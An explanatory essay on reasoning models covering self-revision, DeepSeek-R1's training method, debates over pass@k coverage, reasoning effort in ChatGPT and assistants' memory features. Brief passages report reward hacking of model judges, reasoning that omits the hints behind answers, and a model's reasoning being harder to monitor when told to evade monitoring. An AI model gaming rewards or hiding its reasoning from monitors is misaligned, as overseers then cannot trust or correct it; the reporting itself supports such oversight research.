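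Huang and colleagues also argued that revision should be compared with other uses of the same amount of computation. On word problems, copies of ChatGPT that debated their answers scored 83.0%, while a majority vote among the same number of independent answers (nine) scored 88.2%. A majority vote doesn't work for essays, but a model could write several and choose the best, so revision should be compared with that method too.

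The objection applies to some faults in prose more than others. An essay contains dates, sums and quotations that are either right or wrong, and a model that misremembers a date in the first draft will probably misremember it when it checks. Repetition, a rude tone or a missing section can be seen in the draft itself. Huang and colleagues accept that models can revise for style or safety, because models can judge those qualities fairly well. It is less clear whether a model can tell that an argument is unconvincing or a story dull. There is no answer key for these judgments, and a model that makes them confidently but badly could make each draft worse.

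A later experiment gives some reason to worry about that kind of judgement. In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) had people and five models answer questions and then reconsider their answers. In one task, they read film reviews and estimated the score out of ten that went with each. After reconsidering, the average person's mean squared error fell from 2.43 to 2.00. Every model's error rose, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet's going from 1.59 to 2.06. The models had started out more accurate, so they ended roughly level with the average person. In multiple-choice mathematics, people improved from 83% to 88%, while no model's score moved by more than 1.4 points. Two GPT-5 models showed the same general pattern.

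Tao and colleagues explain this by saying that rereading an answer adds no new information about what is correct. That can't be the whole explanation, since the people had no new information either and still improved. The people changed their answers less often than the models did, and a larger share of their changes were for the better. None of the tasks involved revising prose, but editing also requires judging which parts should stay as they are.

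Outside feedback does not always improve a model's work. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (2026) cites evidence that models can stick to a wrong answer even after a critic who knows the right one tells them what to fix. In summaries of long documents, *LongSumEval* (2026) finds general criticism too vague to guide corrections. It proposes checking a summary with questions and answers, then turning the results into specific instructions for the next draft.

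### Revising a report after each search

A model has more to work with when it writes a research report, because it can look things up between drafts. Han, Chen and colleagues at Google built a system that does this, described in *Deep Researcher with Test-Time Diffusion* (2025). They compared it to diffusion models, which produce a picture by starting from noise and gradually removing it. In their system, a rough report that the model writes mostly from memory takes the place of the noise. The system looks for gaps in the draft, searches the web to fill one of them, and revises the draft with what it finds. It repeats this up to 20 times before writing the final version.

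The system also improves individual parts of the work, such as the plan or the answer to a search question. It writes several versions of each part, has a model grade and criticise them, revises them and merges the results. Han and colleagues added these components one at a time. The first two columns below show how often each version beat OpenAI's Deep Research on two sets of requests for long reports. The last column shows each version's score on GAIA, a set of research questions with known answers.

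| System | General reports | Consulting reports | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 35.0% | 19.6% | 61.8% |
| With a plan and repeated searches | 39.4% | 24.5% | 61.8% |
| With graded and merged versions of each part | 60.9% | 59.8% | 63.0% |
| With a draft revised after each search | 69.1% | 74.5% | 69.1% |

Grading and merging brought the largest gains on reports but hardly helped on GAIA. Another Google model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, compared the reports on helpfulness and comprehensiveness. The graders inside the system had been pushing each part towards the same two qualities, so some of that gain may come from writing in ways that a model judge rates highly. The evidence for revising the draft is stronger, because revision also raised the score on questions with known answers. More searching alone doesn't explain the advantage, since the system that revised its draft did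 better after nine searches than the version without a draft did after 20.

This fits Huang and colleagues' view that models need outside information to correct themselves. Han and colleagues warn that a model that revises its own draft without new information may improve it slowly or end up with a mediocre result.

### Does reasoning before writing help?

Reasoning models could in principle do all of this in their notes before they begin the essay. *R2-Write* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether they do. Qwen3-8B, one of the smaller Qwen3 models, can answer with or without reasoning using the same weights, so its two modes can be compared cleanly.

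| Test | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| WritingBench (many kinds of writing) | 71.2 | 71.8 |
| HelloBench (requests from real users) | 71.9 | 72.2 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 86.8 | 96.4 |
| AIME 2025 (harder mathematics) | 20.9 | 67.3 |

Reasoning more than tripled the score on the hardest mathematics but barely changed the scores for writing. The writing tests can show a difference, since GPT-5 scored 85.9 on WritingBench. Larger models from Qwen and DeepSeek showed the same contrast. A model judge rated the essays these models wrote without reasoning about as highly as those they wrote after reasoning, which counts against Aschenbrenner's comparison. One likely reason for the small effect on writing is that models learn from books and articles that people have already revised, so even their first attempt imitates finished prose.

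Another reason is that the models mostly used their reasoning to plan their prose, and seldom questioned or revised those plans. When they solved mathematics problems, they often checked their results and tried another approach. Liu, Zhang and colleagues therefore trained Qwen3-8B on 3,000 examples of a model finding and fixing faults in a draft. Its WritingBench score rose to 80.7, and reinforcement learning that also rewarded useful revisions raised it to 83.8.

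Only part of the improvement came from learning to revise. A version trained only on the final texts, without the reasoning that led to them, reached 76.7, so more than half of the first gain came from imitating better writing. Copying a larger model's ordinary reasoning brought the score to 78.8. Learning to revise added perhaps two to four points beyond that, which is useful but much smaller than the gain in mathematics.

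Training a model to plan may help even less. *Reverse-Engineered Reasoning for Open-Ended Generation* (2025) describes a model of the same size that learned to think and plan before writing, and reports that its reasoning is competitive with that of top commercial models. But when Liu, Zhang and colleagues applied the method to Qwen3-8B, its WritingBench score rose by just over a point.

### Who decides that an essay got better?

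Most of these results depend on a model to judge the writing. A model judge may favour longer texts, and texts written by itself or a closely related model. When GPT-4 compares two of its own drafts, a bias towards its own style should help both equally. A bias towards length would still help the revised draft, because revision often adds material, as in the table tennis example. When a Google model compares reports from Google and OpenAI, both biases could affect the result. Han and colleagues chose their judge by checking candidates against human ratings of 200 reports, which reduces this risk but does not remove it.

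Letting the judge reason first doesn't reliably improve its verdicts. In *Multi-Crit* (2025), which tested judges that read both text and images, reasoning helped more on checkable problems than on open-ended work. It brought little benefit to larger judges and may have strengthened their biases. In *How LLMs See Creativity* (2026), reasoning did not bring models' ratings of pictures meaningfully closer to people's.

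Skilled readers are slower and more expensive, and they also disagree. The Wikipedia editors who assessed STORM agreed only modestly about the same articles. Their agreement was 0.22 for organisation and at most 0.39 for any quality, where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

The evidence for prose is therefore much weaker than for mathematics, where anyone can check final answers against a key. None of these experiments had skilled readers compare essays by the same model with and without reasoning, or before and after revision. Human ratings can also improve automatic judges. In *Automated Refinement of Essay Scoring Rubrics for Language Models via Reflect-and-Revise* (2025), models that graded essays rewrote their own marking guidelines to match human graders more closely. The rewritten guidelines could work better than detailed ones written by people, even when the models started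 from a minimal set.

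## How were models trained to think before answering, and how much thinking do users get?

In 2022 Wei and colleagues improved a model's arithmetic by putting worked examples in the prompt, without changing its weights. Developers now train reasoning models to write out their reasoning without being asked, check it, and start again when an approach fails. The first such model was OpenAI's o1, released in September 2024. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) compares it with GPT-4o on the 2024 AIME, an American high school mathematics competition. GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems, while o1 solved 74% with one attempt at each. o1's score rose to 83% when its most common answer from 64 attempts was used, and to 93% when a trained scoring program picked the best of 1,000 attempts.

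OpenAI also published plots of o1's AIME accuracy against training compute and inference compute. Accuracy rose smoothly in both, but each step along the axis multiplied the compute, so each further gain required more of it than the last. A version of o1 with extra training for programming contests scored 213 points on the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics with 50 submissions per problem, and 362 points, above the gold medal threshold, with 10,000. Human judges preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o in mathematics, coding and data analysis, but not on some tasks that mainly involved language. This fits the small gains that later researchers found in essay writing.

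Scores have since risen. On GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science questions, GPT-4o scored 50.6% and o1 scored 77.3%, beating the experts with doctorates whom OpenAI had recruited for comparison. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published in September 2026, reports a score of 96.0% for Astra. The model also scored 97.6% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and helped to prove that infinitely many pairs of prime numbers lie at most 186 apart, down from the previous best bound of 240. OpenAI credits advances in pre-training as well as reinforcement learning, so the rise since 2024 does not measure what thinking alone adds.

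### How DeepSeek trained a model to reason

OpenAI said that it had trained o1 by large-scale reinforcement learning but gave no recipe. The Chinese company DeepSeek published one in January 2025, in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). It began with a base model, which had learned only to continue text, and gave it questions in mathematics, programming and logic whose answers a program could check. The experimental model that came out of this, R1-Zero, never saw an example of good reasoning. Its training repeated four steps:

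1. The model writes 16 attempts at a question, each with reasoning followed by an answer.
2. A program scores every attempt. For mathematics it compares the final answer with the key, and for programming it runs tests. There is a further reward for putting the reasoning between the right markers, but none for the quality of the reasoning.
3. The software compares each score with the average for that question.
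4. It adjusts the weights so that attempts above the average become more probable and attempts below it less probable.

Each round covered 32 questions, and training ran for 10,400 rounds, which makes about 5.3 million attempts. The comparison in the third step has a simple formula. If r₁ to r_G are the scores of the G attempts at one question, the advantage of attempt i is

A_i = (r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G),

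where std is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the scores spread. Suppose the model makes four attempts, and only the second is correct. The scores are 0, 1, 0 and 0, with a mean of 0.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43. The correct attempt has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.43 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.43 = −0.58. Other results give other values:

| Correct attempts out of four | Mean score | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
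|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
| 1 | 0.25 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | – |

Training reinforces a rare success more strongly than a routine one. When every attempt fails, as in the first row, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the question. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the model would have to learn from exactly these questions to go beyond its existing ability.

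DeepSeek limited how much one update could change the probability of an attempt. It also penalized the model for drifting away from a reference copy, which DeepSeek updated every 400 rounds. It did not use another neural network to judge the reasoning, because over a long training run a model tends to find ways to get high scores from such a judge without solving the problem, which researchers call reward hacking.

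R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, or to 86.7% when its final answer was the most common of several attempts. Its reasoning grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, although the reward didn't depend on length. It began to check its work and try alternatives, and at one point its use of the word "wait" rose sharply. Length and accuracy both jumped after round 8,200, when DeepSeek doubled the maximum length of an attempt to 65,536 tokens. The old limit had presumably cut off some attempts before they reached an answer.

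R1-Zero's output was hard to read and sometimes mixed English with Chinese. For the released model, R1, DeepSeek first supplied a few thousand examples of readable reasoning. It later rewarded the model for keeping to one language, which slightly lowered its performance. R1 also had to write and converse well, and DeepSeek had no correct answers to check this against, so it used neural networks to score helpfulness and safety. It used the scores based on people's preferences only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 rounds, because longer use could lead to reward hacking.

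This training took little compute compared with pre-training, as Aschenbrenner had predicted. According to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025), R1-Zero's reinforcement learning took 100,000 hours of processor time, or 3.75% of its pre-training compute. Developers have massively increased their spending on reinforcement learning since, so the ratio is a poor guide to the models of late 2026.

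### Did the training create the ability or release it?

A small bill would also make sense if the base model could already do the mathematics and the training merely made it do so more often. Researchers test this by giving the base model many attempts at each problem and counting the problems that it solves at least once, a figure called coverage or pass@k. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each attempt, it solves it at least once in k attempts with probability

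1 − (1 − p)^k.

If a model has a 2% chance of solving a problem on each independent try, it has a 99.4% chance of solving it at least once in 256 tries. A model can therefore fail almost every problem on its first try and still solve nearly all of them within 256 tries.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, ran this comparison on open models with up to 32 billion weights, in mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models solved more problems on the first attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its trained version within 128 attempts. In one training run, first-try accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while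 the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell. The base models also assigned fairly high probability to the trained models' solutions, much as they did to their own. Yue and colleagues concluded that the training makes a model better at choosing among solutions it could already produce, but also makes it lose some of the rarer ones.

One objection is that a model with hundreds of attempts can get the right number by luck. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) compares one of the same pairs of models again, counting an attempt only if its reasoning is also correct. By that measure, the trained model leads at every number of attempts up to 1,024. Yue and colleagues had foreseen this objection and had themselves read the solutions to the hardest problems. Among the hardest school word problems, the base model got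 25 right, and for 24 of those at least one solution was sound. That is a small sample, and school problems are easier than the AIME. But they also found that base models overtook the trained ones in programming, where a program is very unlikely to pass every test by chance, so luck does not explain the whole result.

Another objection is that coverage can fall because models are overtrained on problems they can already solve. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that a model which solves a problem once in eight attempts is practically certain to solve it within 256. Most training updates go to such problems, where they cannot raise coverage but make the model's solutions more alike. In their experiment with a 7-billion-weight model, the last three quarters of the training, from the fifth pass through the data to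 the twentieth, raised first-try accuracy on two hard benchmarks from 37.3% to 37.7% and cut coverage from 75.2% to 70.6%.

The trained model solved some problems that the base model had failed 256 times, but coverage still declined because it failed a larger number that the base model had solved. When Chen and colleagues trained only on problems with no success in eight attempts, coverage on difficult benchmarks rose above the base model's. Their method gave every failure a score of −1 instead of comparing it with the other attempts in its group, so even eight failures could steer the model away from its usual mistakes. Failing 256 times doesn't prove that a model can't solve a problem, since a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has a 77% chance of failing 256 times in a row.

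The clearest case of a new ability comes from *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025). The researchers turned an old computer game, in which players build machines that sort robots by the colours on their tapes, into a small programming language that no model could have seen before, and wrote new puzzles for it. On one family of puzzles, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights never succeeded in 128 attempts. Ordinary training failed, as expected from the first row of the table. The researchers then gave partial credit for each test a program passed. This alone soon stopped helping, but by then the model occasionally produced a complete solution. When they went back to rewarding only complete solutions, the success rate stayed below 1% for about 450 rounds, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

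That is hard to describe as more frequent use of a skill the model already had. In related tests on programs that simulate bouncing balls, trained models handled harder versions and new combinations of familiar features, but they still did badly when a problem called for a different kind of solution.

Length of training may also matter. Yue and colleagues left open whether much longer runs would beat the base model, and Sun and colleagues cite a prolonged run called ProRL that widened the range of letter puzzles a model could solve, where it had started out weak. Yao, Yu and colleagues (2025) offer an explanation in *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary*. The expected change in a token's score is proportional to the probability the model already gives it. Early in training, an excellent but improbable step rarely comes up, so its score hardly changes, while the score of a decent,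 common step rises. Once the common step is almost certain, its score stops rising, and the better step can begin to replace it on the rare occasions it appears. Coverage would therefore shrink first and grow later. They showed the full sequence only in a toy example with a handful of possible actions, whereas a real solution involves thousands of tokens.

#### What the base model has to bring

Nobody knows exactly what data a commercial base model was trained on, which makes these results hard to interpret. In *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models*, Zhang, Neubig and Yue (2025) avoided this problem by training tiny models from scratch on artificial word problems that took 2 to 10 arithmetic operations. Reinforcement learning never raised coverage on problems of that length, but it raised coverage on longer ones by up to 42%, provided that the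 problems used for reinforcement learning were slightly too hard for the model, at 11 to 14 operations.

Zhang and colleagues also changed the setting of the stories, for instance from a zoo to a school. Training carried the skill over to the new setting when that setting had made up 1% of the pre-training text, but not when it had made up 0.1% or none.

This reconciles much of the evidence. Yue and colleagues tested mathematics and code, which base models have read in bulk, and found that training brought out abilities the models already had. Sun and colleagues found new abilities when they tested a language that nobody had seen. In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) found both effects in one model, Qwen3-14B. They measured coverage, the share of problems a model solves at least once in a given number of attempts. After training on mathematics, the model's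 coverage on mathematics problems at 1,024 attempts was usually lower than before. On BoxNet, a puzzle that it had rarely solved, its coverage rose from 34% to 51%.

Cheng and colleagues also found that the trained model tried fewer different methods per question than the base model, 2.66 on average against 3.24. Yet 12.7% of its answers used a method that appeared in none of the base model's 16 answers to the same question. In one programming task, the base model compared every pair of positions in all 16 answers, while the trained model used binary search, a much faster way to look something up, in 11 answers. The base model had used binary search on a different question, so a method that seems new on one problem may be one the model could already use and now uses more readily.

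Researchers still disagree about whether training can teach a model to combine skills that it has only practised separately. *Select and Improve* (2026) describes an experiment in which a model learned to chain three to five sub-problems only if it had first seen examples with two. The paper acknowledges that this conflicts with work by Yuan and colleagues, whose model learned combinations it had never seen. *Primitives and Paths* (2026) takes Yuan's result as evidence that the view that training only releases abilities a model already has cannot explain every gain.

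Cai and colleagues got around the problem by adding a teacher. In each of three rounds, their models learned from about 20 worked solutions to problems at the edge of their ability, then returned to reinforcement learning. Coverage at 256 attempts rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The new ideas came from the teacher, which fits Yue and colleagues' finding that copying a stronger model's reasoning does widen coverage.

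Studies of models' internals have not settled whether training releases reasoning ability that a model already has or creates new ability. Bangera and Gupta (2026), in *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind*, followed a 1-billion-weight model through training and argue for release, because its internal signals for detecting a faulty step never got sharper. But first-try accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3%, so there was little improvement to explain, and coverage also rose, from 94.5% to 96.9%. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) reports 13 internal features connected with reasoning that were absent at the start of training and present at the end, and presents them as evidence of creation.

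For competition mathematics, "unhobbling" is a fair description of most of what training did. The word fits less well at the edge of a model's ability, where training seems to build new procedures out of parts the model already had, and often needs partial credit or a teacher to get started. All of the coverage figures come from models with at most 32 billion weights, so they may not carry over to a system like Astra. Bringing out an ability the model already had also matters to users. Somebody who asks a question once cannot use a correct answer mixed in with 255 wrong ones, so a model that is right 78% of the time is better for them than one that is right 16% of the time.

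### When more thinking is wasted or does harm

DeepSeek's formula gives every token in an attempt the same advantage. If the final answer is right, training also reinforces the dead ends and needless checks that came before it. In *Thinker*, Chung, Du and Fu (2025) blame this for much of models' long, repetitive reasoning, which researchers call overthinking. They split the task into four parts with separate rewards: a quick answer of at most 1,000 tokens, a check of that answer, a slower second try if the check fails, and a short summary of the solution. For a small Qwen model, average accuracy on seven benchmarks was 27.9% with this method, compared with 24.9% under ordinary training. The quick answers alone scored 26.8%, which was also higher than the ordinarily trained model scored with its longer reasoning.

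*Shorter but not Worse* (2025) describes a training run in which a model's score on the 2025 AIME rose from about 33% to 70% while its answers became shorter. The developers achieved this by keeping easy problems in the training data. Earlier, R1-Zero's answers had grown longer as it improved, which suggested that better reasoning means longer reasoning.

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema and colleagues (2025) built tasks on which models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. In one task, models had to say how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but the question also included irrelevant probabilities. Claude models became more distracted by such details the longer they reasoned. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions but tended to apply the solution of a famous problem to questions that only resembled it. Gema and colleagues designed the tasks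 to bring out these failures, so the results do not show how often they happen in ordinary use.

The best-known criticism of reasoning models is Apple's *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025). Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues gave the models puzzles that can be made steadily harder, such as the Tower of Hanoi, in which the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another. Once the puzzles passed a certain size, accuracy fell to zero. The models also wrote less reasoning as they approached that point, even though they had tokens left.

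Alex Lawsen replied within days that the test confused the ability to reason with the ability to write out a long answer. A tower of n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so 15 discs take 32,767, too many to list within the permitted output. Some of the river-crossing puzzles in the test had no solution at all. When Lawsen asked for a short program that would print the moves, the models wrote one. His reply doesn't explain every failure, but the collapse is also a doubtful measure of reasoning because small error rates add up over many moves. Ten discs take 1,023 moves, and a model with a 99.9% chance of getting each move right will still fail almost two times in three. Apple's experiment is better evidence that models make mistakes in long, exact procedures than that they cannot work out what to do.

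### How much thinking ChatGPT users get

Thinking costs money because the provider charges for reasoning tokens as output. OpenAI charges developers $50 per million output tokens to use Astra through their own software. A 200-token reply costs one cent without reasoning and about a dollar after 20,000 tokens of reasoning. By Aschenbrenner's conversion, a working week of thought is 240,000 tokens, which costs $12, not including the charge for what the model reads. Twelve dollars is very little for a week of skilled work, but a lot to spend on a question about a recipe. Developers can also pay twice the price for up to twice the speed.

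When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, ChatGPT began automatically routing some questions to a reasoning model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that month that the share of free users who used a reasoning model on a given day had risen from under 1% to 7%, and the share of Plus subscribers from 7% to 24%. Before GPT-5, almost all free users were still getting answers without a reasoning step, nearly a year after o1's release.

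OpenAI soon reversed part of this. A December 2025 company notice, quoted by Gizmodo, ended automatic switching for people on the free plan and on Go, a cheap subscription. They would get the quick model unless they selected Thinking from a menu. OpenAI presented the change as giving users more choice, while Gizmodo's headline attributed it to cost. Few people change a default, so the share of free users who get reasoning may well have dropped.

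Paying users kept automatic switching for longer. It was on by default in a menu TechRadar reviewed in 2026, and OpenAI's instructions for GPT-5.5 explain how to turn it off. The TechRadar reviewer preferred Instant for simple facts, such as the speed of a jumbo jet, because they might forget the question if they had to wait more than ten seconds.

In August 2026 OpenAI gave Plus and Pro subscribers a slider for how much thought goes into an answer. Free users moved to a smaller model, GPT-5.6 Luna, with unlimited text chats and a Think button, according to Android Authority's *OpenAI just made ChatGPT's latest model more accessible to non-paying users* (2026). At first the slider's lowest setting still ran an older model, as KNTS noted in *ChatGPT gets a GPT-5.6 Sol reasoning slider as Luna expands free chats*. Since the arrival of GPT-6, OpenAI's help pages list these settings:

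| Setting | Free and Go | Paid plans with GPT-6 |
|---|---|---|
| Instant: quick replies | GPT-5.6 Luna | GPT-6 Sol |
| Think: harder questions | GPT-5.6 Luna | – |
| Medium, High, Extra High | – | GPT-6 Sol |
| Pro: difficult or long tasks | – | GPT-6 Pro, which runs on Astra |

The options vary by plan. OpenAI offers GPT-6 Pro to Pro, Business and Enterprise customers. Plus subscribers get Astra only in ChatGPT Work and in Codex, the company's coding tool. The highest published scores are therefore a poor guide to an ordinary chat, especially since OpenAI reports each model's best result at any level of effort. Someone on the free plan who never presses Think gets a smaller model on its quickest setting. For that person, the 2024 complaint that chatbots mostly do not think before they answer is still partly true, though the cause is now a default setting.

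### Does the written reasoning show how the model got its answer?

OpenAI hid o1's reasoning from users and showed them a summary, partly for competitive reasons. It also wanted to check the reasoning for signs that a model was manipulating someone, and decided not to train the reasoning to look acceptable because that would teach the model to disguise it. These checks work only if the reasoning reflects what produces the answer.

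The reasoning a model writes before answering often leaves out the real reason for its answer. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic slipped hints about the answer into questions and looked at cases where the hint had changed a model's reply. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of those cases and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%. In the rest, the models justified their answers without mentioning it.

In September 2026 OpenAI said that Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, in tests where the models were told to evade monitoring. It attributed this to Astra's greater control over what it writes on simpler tasks and its ability to solve problems in fewer written steps. Astra still seemed to have trouble hiding the reasoning that complex tasks require. The limits on a single pass would explain this, since a model that cannot reach an answer without written steps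 has to put the necessary information somewhere in them. As models solve harder problems in one pass, fewer tasks will require them to write that information down.

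## What does an assistant remember once a conversation ends?

All the reasoning a model writes stays in one conversation, and the next chat starts with an empty context window. To carry anything over, ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini rely on product memory, where the service keeps notes about the user outside the model and adds them to later conversations.

### One fact from chat to chat

OpenAI's *Dreaming*, which introduced ChatGPT's current memory system in June 2026, uses the example of a user who is going to Singapore in July. The fact passes through five steps:

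1. The user mentions the trip while asking for an itinerary. ChatGPT's first memory system needed a strong cue to save this, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The present one goes through past chats in the background and picks up facts that come up naturally.
2. The software writes the trip into a text about the user.
3. When July is over, it changes the entry to say that the user went to Singapore in July 2026.
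4. In a later chat, ChatGPT looks for stored information that is likely to improve its answer.
5. The software adds this information to the context window, and the model reads it together with the new question.

Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *PersistBench*, write the last step as a formula. If M is the set of stored statements about a user and q is the new question, the model receives the prompt

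p = M ‖ q,

where ‖ means that one text follows the other. In the simplest version, which many assistants use, the software doesn't select anything and includes the whole of M every time.

OpenAI gives an example of the third step failing. A user back home in California asks for takeaway that is still available tonight. With the old entry in its context window, the model recommends all-night restaurants in Singapore, where it is 5:19 in the morning. With the new entry, it recommends places near the user's home.

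None of these steps changes the model's weights. The notes are ordinary text, so users can take them to a competitor. In March 2026 Anthropic made it easier to copy and paste a history from another chatbot into Claude, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Tries to Win Users From ChatGPT With Memory Feature* (2026). Google's *Release Notes* (2026) announced a similar tool for Gemini the same month.

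Conversations can also affect the weights of later models. OpenAI may use chats and remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models if the user has left a setting for this on, according to *Memory in ChatGPT*. This changes a model for everyone who uses it. Getting a deployed model to learn lastingly from its own experience is a separate, harder problem.

### How the three products store memories

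ChatGPT's memory began in April 2024 as a list of short notes. OpenAI now compares that version to talking to someone who wrote a few things down and forgot the rest. In April 2025 the company added a background process, which it calls dreaming, that draws on the whole chat history. ChatGPT used both the notes and dreaming for a year because dreaming was not good enough to work alone. A stronger version of dreaming has worked without the notes since June 2026. The Decoder's *ChatGPT now saves narrative dossiers about you* describes the result as a prose profile divided into categories such as work, hobbies and travel.

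OpenAI launched the new system on 4 June for Plus and Pro subscribers in the United States and later extended it to more countries and plans, according to Kosmo's *Neue Memory-Funktion*. It could offer the system to free users only after reducing the required computation to about a fifth of the original amount. Some users can still switch back to the list of notes.

Anthropic's first design, in 2025, let Claude search old chats when a user asked. Willison liked that each search appeared on the screen, whereas ChatGPT built its profile of the user out of sight. Anthropic then added a summary of the user's chats, which the software rewrote every 24 hours. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) date the summary to October 2025 for the Max and Pro plans and March 2026 for free users. Because the summary was updated daily, a user who mentioned in the morning that a trip had moved to August might still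 get advice for July that afternoon.

On 10 July 2026 Anthropic replaced the summary with separate entries that Claude reads and updates during the conversation, so the next chat has the new date. In August it extended this memory to Cowork, its agent for office tasks. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* says memory works there only when Cowork runs in the cloud. Memory is on by default for Free, Pro and Max users, but companies on Team and Enterprise plans have to turn it on. Searching old chats still requires a paid plan.

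Google gave paying Gemini subscribers memory across chats in February 2025, according to The Free Press Journal's *Gemini Gets 'Memory Summary' Page That Lets Users See, Edit & Delete*. That August it began extending the feature to free users, with the setting on by default, 9to5Google (2025) reported. Since January 2026, a feature called Personal Intelligence has also let Gemini use a person's Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search data, but it is off until the user connects an app. It first required a paid plan in the United States, and Google made it free for all users there in March, according to *Find out what’s new in the Gemini app in March's Gemini Drop* (2026). With Gmail connected, Gemini could learn about the Singapore trip from a flight confirmation the user never mentioned. ChatGPT can also draw on connected apps, depending on plan and region.

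### What users can see, correct and delete

Until recently, Gemini users had few ways to inspect individual memories, and some complained about this on Google's developer forum. In November 2026 Google introduced a summary that people can edit line by line, which Engadget's *You can now see and edit what Google Gemini remembers about you* describes. Officially it is for adults in the United States with a paid plan, but Keverenge (2026), in *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary to let you see and edit*, found it working in a browser on a free account elsewhere. The three products now offer these controls:

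| | ChatGPT | Claude | Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the user can read | A summary, which may leave things out | All entries, by topic | A summary of the main details |
| How to correct it | Type a correction or mark a passage | Edit a topic, or tell Claude in a chat | Rewrite a line, or type a request |
| After deleting a chat | A separately saved memory can remain | Entries made from the chat remain | Gemini no longer draws on that chat |
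| After turning memory off | Past chats remain and can supply memories again later | Pausing keeps the entries, resetting deletes them | Old memories remain |
| Chat that creates no memories | Temporary chat | Incognito chat | Temporary chat |

Deleting a fact can take more steps than the table shows. To remove the Singapore trip from ChatGPT, a user has to delete it from the summary and the saved memories, delete every chat and file that mentions it, and disconnect Gmail if the booking is there. The "Don't mention this again" button only makes ChatGPT bring the fact up less often. OpenAI may also keep logs of deleted saved memories for up to 30 days. Google gives similar advice for facts from connected apps, which require the user to both delete the chat and disconnect the app.

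Until Claude's design changed in July, deleting a conversation also removed its contents from the daily summary. Under the new design, entries remain when a conversation is deleted, so the user has to find and delete them separately, though the user can now read every entry.

ChatGPT's profile is harder to check because it includes inferences. Tom's Guide's *ChatGPT's new memory builds a profile of you on its own* points out that people can easily spot a wrong fact they once stated, but may never notice a wrong assumption that affects every later answer. For example, according to Heute's *So findest du heraus, was ChatGPT über dich weiß*, the profile may wrongly describe someone who reads repair guides for a week as a keen handyman, or someone who looks up places near a holiday destination as living there.

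### How well does memory work?

OpenAI compared its three systems in its own tests. One measured how often ChatGPT used a fact from an earlier chat, such as which camera the user owns, when a request depended on it. ChatGPT succeeded in 41.5% of cases with the 2024 system, 67.9% with the 2025 system and 82.8% with the 2026 system, according to The Decoder's report on the company's announcement. Another test measured whether ChatGPT respected preferences, for instance by suggesting vegetarian meals to a vegetarian, and that score rose from 31.4% to 71.3%. The third used requests whose right answer changes over time, like the one about takeaway food, and the score rose from 52.2% in 2025 to 75.1% in 2026.

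The failure rate for recall therefore fell from nearly three in five to about one in six, which users should notice. But ChatGPT still gets a quarter of the time-dependent requests wrong. All three tests also use only requests where knowing something about the user improves the answer, so they can't measure how often ChatGPT uses its memory when it shouldn't.

The best-known independent test is LongMemEval, which Wu and colleagues presented in 2025. A system receives a long history of chats between a user and an assistant and then answers a question about it. There are 500 questions, which cover five abilities. Applied to the Singapore trip, they might look like this:

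| Ability | Example |
|---|---|
| Finding a stated fact | Which hotel did I book? |
| Combining several chats | How many trips have I planned this year? |
| Reasoning about time | How long after buying my camera did I fly? |
| Using the latest information | When do I leave? (The user has moved the trip from July to August.) |
| Declining to answer | What was my seat number? (The user never gave one.) |

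Each history in the shorter version of the test has about 115,000 tokens in 30 to 40 chats, according to *RecMem* (2026). The longer version has 500 chats and about 1.5 million tokens, according to *Joint Optimization of Multi-agent Memory System* (2026). *Beyond Recall* (2026) reports that published scores for memory systems range from 68% to 85%, depending on the provider, the model and the version of the test. A system that scores 85% gets about 75 of the 500 questions wrong.

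These scores do not measure memory alone. The shorter history would have fitted into GPT-4 Turbo's context window in 2024, so a model can simply read all of it. *Memanto* (2026) cites analyses suggesting that, as context windows grow, scores on such tests depend more on how well the model reasons and less on the design of its memory. The same caution applies to OpenAI's figures, since a better model can make better use of the same notes.

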